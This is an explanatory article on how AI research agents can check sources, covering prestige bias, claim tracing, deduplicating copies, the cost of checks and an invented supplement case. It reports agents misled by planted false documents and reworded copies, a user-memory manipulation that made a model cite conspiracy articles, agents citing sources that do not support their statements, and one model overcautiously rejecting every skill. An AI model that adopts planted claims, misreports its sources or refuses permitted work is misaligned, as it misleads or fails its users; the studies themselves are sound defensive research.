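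No agent could test every website during a run, so the developer should test publishers in advance and share the results among all its agents. The developer should pick some of the publishers at random, because a sample from the top search results would again favour visible ones. It should first remove sites whose owners it can't identify, or content farms would fill the sample. Like any check of a track record, the test works only for claims already known to be true or false.

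Hiding sources' names is easier, and it reduced the political lean in Dai and colleagues' tests. But they advise against it as a general solution, because names also help a model avoid unreliable sites and planted pages. Hiding names also wouldn't remove the preferences that Alemohammad and colleagues found, which persisted when names were hidden.

Telling the model to ignore prestige is less dependable. Jinadu and colleagues tried two instructions and measured how often the models' explanations mentioned prestige and how often swapping the details changed the recommendation.

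| Instruction | Explanations that mention prestige | Recommendations that change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Don't consider fame, institutions or citation counts | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Judge only the abstract and ignore all prestige | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The instructions reduced the models' mentions of prestige much more than their sensitivity to it, so a developer who read only the explanations would greatly overestimate how well the instructions had worked. The milder instruction made the three most capable models slightly more sensitive to prestige, by 3.9 percentage points on average. Dai and colleagues' requests for unbiased citations also backfired in nearly every case.

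Appeals can correct mistakes that a developer's own tests miss. To appeal, a publisher needs to know its rating and the reasons for it, and needs somewhere to send evidence that the rating is wrong. It has none of these when an agent's source preferences are learned, but the developer could still publish measurements of which outlets its agents cite and retest any publisher that submits a record of checked claims. Large publishers have more staff to write appeals, so a developer that relied on appeals alone would mostly correct the ratings of large publishers.

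User control takes some power away from the companies, but it can replace an institution's bias with the user's. Hagar gave models a one-sentence memory about the user before each election question. A memory that the user liked a certain publisher raised the share of answers that cited it among their first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. When told that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models never cited such articles. A model can cite an article without endorsing it, but the users hadn't asked for different sources.

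Users are also unlikely to notice such changes. In Yang's data, people's choice between two answers was not significantly related to the quality or political leaning of the news outlets cited. A setting the user chooses is therefore safer than a preference the agent infers from old conversations. The agent could state the setting at the top of its report and list any highly reliable sources it left out because of it.

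## How can an agent combine these checks on a limited budget?

A developer can test publishers before a run, but the agent must decide during the run which claims and sources to check. If a search returns a hundred pages, looking up every publisher and tracing every figure would take far longer than the research itself. Most of that work also wouldn't affect the report's conclusion, which can hold even if the report contains many small errors.

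### Seven steps

The checks described so far fit together in this order:

1. List the claims that the conclusion depends on.
2. Trace each of them to its origin.
3. Use reputation to choose which other pages to open.
4. Look up sources that are unfamiliar or have an interest in the answer.
5. Group sources by origin before counting them.
6. Check for signs of capture where much is at stake.
7. Recheck the important claims before writing.

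The agent can find the claims that matter by asking whether its conclusion would change if each one were false. The verdict on the congestion charge depends on how far nitrogen dioxide fell and whether newer engines explain the fall, but not on the exact day the charge began. Checking small claims separately can also save money. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a system that checks an answer one sub-question at a time. The system was more accurate than two methods that judge or merge whole answers, and it cost less, partly because it stops early and stores results for reuse. An agent can also store and reuse its publisher lookups.

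Tracing matters because agents tend to stop searching once they find a page with a ready-made answer. *DRNoise* (2026) tested this with 100 questions that agents could answer by combining records such as shipping schedules and safety certificates. GPT-5.4 got about 82% right. After the researchers added one document that stated a wrong answer outright, it got about 16% right and averaged 4.5 searches per question instead of 7.1. A general instruction to verify evidence raised its score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Instructions to test summaries against the underlying records raised it to between 64 and 67. The researchers wrote those instructions knowing what the false documents looked like, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

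Checking a source's reputation is quick enough to do for every search result, so an agent can use it to choose which results to open. The agent should still open a few unrated sources, and it shouldn't rely on reputation alone to decide whether a claim is true. In the same experiment, GPT-5.4 abandoned a correct answer 54% of the time when the false claim came from an anonymous forum post, and 83% when it came from what looked like an audit report.

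Lookups are most useful for publishers the agent doesn't know, since looking up a well-known one like Reuters would change almost nothing about how much the agent trusts it. A familiar source still needs a lookup if it may profit from the claim.

Agents often skip the grouping step. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant cited several web addresses with the same origin in 33.2% of 256 runs, all of which had passed a check for correct answers. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a strict rule that two items count as independent only if they share no original sources. But *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) points out that a program can also mistake a new observation for a repeat and discard its evidence.

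Merging copies before the model reads them, as suggested earlier, seems more dependable than telling the model about them. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) told models that three reports were reprints of one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, but a smaller model, phi4, still accepted 82%. In a separate test with claims inserted into 15,084 real news articles, they used a program to show two models only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from about 60% to 9%, or to 34% when the copies were reworded with invented details. The two models also accepted fewer true claims, by 2.4 and 10 percentage points.

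Checking for capture can take the longest, so the agent should do it when the conclusion depends heavily on an institution with a stake in the matter and a mistake would have serious consequences.

The last step catches the agent's own errors. It also catches false documents that arrived late, which did the most damage in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Careful people need this step too. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports that five of 15 claims in its own draft failed when checked against the sources. The source contradicted one, and the other four were broader than the evidence.

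### When is a check worth its cost?

A check has value only if its result could change what the agent does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) applies this principle to agents that act on stored notes. In one example, an agent that saved a delivery address 60 days ago can reasonably send printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The address is equally uncertain in both cases, but a mistake would do more harm in the second.

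The same reasoning works for a claim in a report. Suppose the agent is 90% sure of a claim, and a check gives the right verdict 90% of the time. Leaving the claim out counts as a loss of 1 unit for the user, and running the check counts as a loss of 0.1. If the check supports the claim, the chance that the claim is false drops from 10% to 1.2%. If the check contradicts it, that chance rises to 50%. The table gives the average loss for each choice.

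| Cost of stating the claim if it is false | State it unchecked | Check it first | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.1 | 1 |

In the top row, the check is a waste because, even after an unfavourable result, stating the claim would carry an average loss of 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as leaving it out. In the bottom row, the agent should leave the claim out without checking, because even after a favourable result, the remaining 1.2% risk would make the average loss from stating it too high. Checking is the best choice when the loss from a mistake is between about 3 and 72.

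A more reliable check would change the bottom row. If the check were never wrong, the average loss with checking would be only 0.2, so when the stakes are high the agent should look for a very reliable check instead of settling for a quick one.

Wang and colleagues built a program on this principle and tested it on simulated tasks. It spent 33.9% less on checking than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither the program nor the policy let a harmful action through. The program estimated its probabilities from thousands of training examples. A research agent seldom has that many, but it can still use rough estimates to rank its checks and start with those most likely to change the answer relative to the budget they use.

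### An invented case

This case is invented, including the product and all the numbers. A user asks whether a food supplement called Halvorin prevents colds, and the agent finds five sources:

- A national health agency states on its official website that Halvorin cuts the number of colds by at least a fifth.
- Two newspapers report this, citing the agency.
- In a forum thread, most people say Halvorin worked for them. One complains that the agency used to give different advice.
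- A university team reports in a little-known journal that a trial with 2,000 adults found no difference in colds.

Before reading anything, the agent gives the agency's claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Based on the agency's reputation, it expects the agency to publish such a claim 90% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. Taken alone, each newspaper story would have a ratio of 4, and the thread would have a ratio of 1.5.

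If the claimed effect existed, the university's trial was large enough to detect it 90% of the time and would miss it 10% of the time. If Halvorin did nothing, the trial would find no effect 95% of the time. The ratio for finding no effect is therefore 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105.

An agent that goes by reputation alone relies on the agency and never opens the little-known journal:

1/4 × 9 = 2.25, a probability of 69%

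An agent that counts sources reads all five and treats them as separate evidence:

1/4 × 9 × 4 × 4 × 1.5 × 0.105 = 5.7, a probability of 85%

This agent has read the best study available and is now more confident in the claim that the study contradicts.

An agent that follows the full procedure starts by tracing the claim. The newspapers did no reporting of their own, and the agency's page has one reference, a trial with 60 people that Halvorin's manufacturer ran two years ago. The agent then finds that a public body funded the university team's trial and that the team registered its plan in advance. The thread is poor evidence, because people who take a supplement and stay well will credit it whether or not it works. But the agent can check the complaint about changed advice. In an archived copy of the page from March, the agency called the evidence insufficient. It changed the page in June,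 the month it announced a sponsorship deal with the manufacturer.

The agent now estimates that the manufacturer would have reported success 60% of the time if the claim were true and 40% of the time if it were false, a ratio of 1.5. It also puts the chance that the agency would have endorsed Halvorin regardless at 80%:

likelihood ratio of the endorsement = (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10) ≈ 1.2

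1/4 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.105 = 0.047, a probability of about 5%

| Method | Probability that Halvorin cuts colds by a fifth | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation alone | 69% | It probably does |
| Counting sources | 85% | It very probably does |
| Full procedure | 5% | It almost certainly doesn't, though a smaller effect is possible |

The agent can also work out which checks mattered. If it had traced the claim to the manufacturer but neither read the university's trial nor looked for signs of capture, it would have put the claim at 77%. Reading the trial alone would have lowered this to 26%, and finding the signs of capture alone would have lowered it to 31%. Either check would have stopped the agent from recommending Halvorin. If it could do only one, it should have read the trial, which takes a single page and doesn't require guessing at the agency's motives.

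### Stating, disputing or declining

How sure the agent should be before it answers also depends on the stakes. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, give a simple rule. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, declining to answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs λ. An agent that is right with probability *p* gains *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average by answering, so it should answer only if

*p* > λ/(1 + λ)

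The threshold is 50% if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, 80% if it does four times as much harm, and 90% if it does nine times as much.

After the full procedure, the agent is about 95% sure that Halvorin doesn't cut colds by a fifth, which is enough to say so even at the 90% threshold. If it had read the trial but found no signs of capture, it would be only 74% sure, and at an 80% threshold it should report that the agency and the university team disagree.

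An agent should be specific when it reports a disagreement. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) includes a scoring guide for assistants that face conflicting records. Under this guide, the best answers match each major source to its claim, explain what remains uncertain and what would settle it, and give only low-risk advice in the meantime. For Halvorin, the agent could say that a second independent trial would help, and that nobody should stop a prescribed medicine to take the supplement.

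Declining makes sense when the agent is below the threshold and no check within its budget could lift it above. Common training methods discourage this. If training rewards correct answers and treats wrong answers and refusals alike, λ is 0 and guessing never scores worse than declining. Yang and colleagues trained a small model this way and tested it on questions whose supporting evidence they had removed. It declined between 3% and 14% of these questions, down from 47% before the training. An agent can also be too cautious, as Claude was when it rejected every OpenClaw skill.

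### Systems that build in some of the steps

In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to have models use source ratings. They labelled each document high, medium or low in credibility, based on its relevance. They lowered the label if the document was old and never set it higher than the source's rating. On news questions where at least half the articles were fake, Mistral-7B scored 0.20 out of 1 without labels and 0.32 with them. A version trained to use the labels scored 0.61. The researchers had made the fake articles themselves, so every source rating was correct. The experiment shows that a model can learn to use good ratings, but an agent on the open web still has to obtain them.

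*VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) has a model rate each page during the research, with separate scores from 1 to 5 for relevance and credibility. If the results are relevant but not credible, the agent looks for a more authoritative source. When a new finding contradicts an earlier one, the system records the contradiction and keeps both findings.

VeriTrace scored 52.6 on a test of research reports, where 50 means as good as an expert's report. Its best rival scored 50.8 with the same underlying model. Models graded the reports on qualities such as insight and readability. VeriTrace's citations were 68% to 73% accurate, no better than those of most rival systems. Its page scores are also based on the CRAAP test, the checklist that has students judge a page without checking elsewhere, so they may miss problems that only an outside search would reveal.

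Zhao, Hao and colleagues turned several of the steps into a reward for training. Their scoring model checks in order whether an answer cites a relevant page, uses more than one source, uses sources with separate origins, identifies conflicts and resolves them sensibly. Training a small model on this reward raised its average score from 2.83 to 4.19 out of 7, as judged by a separate model. The score measures how well an answer uses its sources, so a false answer could still get full marks.

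Yang and colleagues added eight reworded copies of a false claim to a collection of Wikipedia passages, and existing agents gave up 58% to 73% of their correct answers, mostly because the copies filled the top search results. Agents that still found the original passage adopted the false claim 25% to 34% of the time, compared with 70% to 85% for those that didn't. Their method, EchoSpec, trains an agent to keep searching past the copies and to decline to answer if it doesn't find the original passage. This reduced the share of abandoned answers to about 30%. The trained agents still found the original passage in only about a quarter of runs with eight copies, so part of the improvement probably comes from declining more often.

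None of these systems looks up who owns or funds a source, or checks an institution for capture.

### Good sources, unsupported sentences

An agent can choose its sources well and still misreport them. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes an agent that wrote that the British competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The agent cited the regulator's own page, which gives the date as 3 November. That source would have passed a reputation check, lateral reading and a check for capture.

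In DeepTRACE's August 2025 results, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured the share of relevant statements that none of an answer's listed sources supported. It was 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode, 53.6% for Gemini's, 90.2% for Copilot's and 97.5% for Perplexity's. YouChat's research mode listed 57 sources per answer on average, yet 74.6% of its relevant statements had no support in any of them. These figures are approximate, because a model judged the support and agreed only moderately with human judges (a correlation of 0.62). The researchers also couldn't open about 15% of the pages, some of which may have supported the statements.

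In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant. But the pages supported the statements they were cited for only 39% to 77% of the time.

They then gave two of the models different limits on tool calls, such as searches, and measured how often the cited page supported the statement.

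| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages, but the researchers' method of matching citations to sentences may explain part of the fall in scores. Their program applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so a report with longer passages between citations would score lower even if the model read its sources equally well. They also counted a statement as a failure if the cited page merely didn't mention it, so the figures don't show how many statements were false.

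Even so, the results support ending the search once another page is unlikely to change the conclusion, and spending the rest of the budget on rechecking. Stopping after two searches would be a mistake, though, because the agent might never find the university's trial of Halvorin.

Rechecking seems to work when the agent does it. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), one of two models made 33 unsupported claims in 512 final answers, and corrected all 33 when given evidence against them. In another of the study's tests, automatic checking before the final answer removed a net 10 errors from 64 answers and didn't make any correct answer wrong.

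The cheapest checks, whether a link opens and whether a quotation appears on the page, need only an ordinary program. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check references, puts the cost of a language model at about 100 times that of such programs. The agent can therefore save the model for judging whether a quotation supports the sentence that cites it. The agent should compare each sentence with the page and not just with its notes, which may already contain the kinds of error that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes.

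### What to show the user

The user needs enough information to disagree with the agent's judgment of a source, which a bare link doesn't provide. For each claim that the conclusion depends on, the report should quote the source exactly, so that the user can check the claim on the spot, and give the source's date and kind of evidence. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) aims to make medical answers this easy to check. SCEPTER, a medical system described in *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026), keeps the title, year, journal and study design attached to every claim it extracts, and drops any recommendation that it can't link to a paper.

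Neither of those practices would tell a reader that two newspapers had copied the health agency or that a manufacturer sponsored it. The report needs to add where each claim originated, who has an interest in it, and which checks the agent made. For Halvorin, it could include this table alongside the quotations and links:

| Source | Claim about Halvorin | Origin of the claim | Interest | What the agent checked |
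|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health agency, page changed in June | Cuts colds by at least a fifth | Manufacturer's trial with 60 people | Manufacturer sponsors the agency | Its only reference and the March version of the page |
| Two newspapers, June | Same as the agency | The agency's page | None found | Whether they did their own reporting (they didn't) |
| University team, this year | No difference in colds | Its own trial with 2,000 adults | None found, public funding | Funder and registered plan |
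| Forum thread | Mostly "it worked for me" | Personal experience | Unknown | Only the remark about changed advice |

The agent should write "none found" in the table only if it looked, and "not checked" if it didn't. A blank cell or a reassuring phrase would make an unchecked source look as safe as one that passed. A table of 60 sources would be unreadable, so the agent should include only the sources behind the main claims and put the rest in an ordinary reference list.
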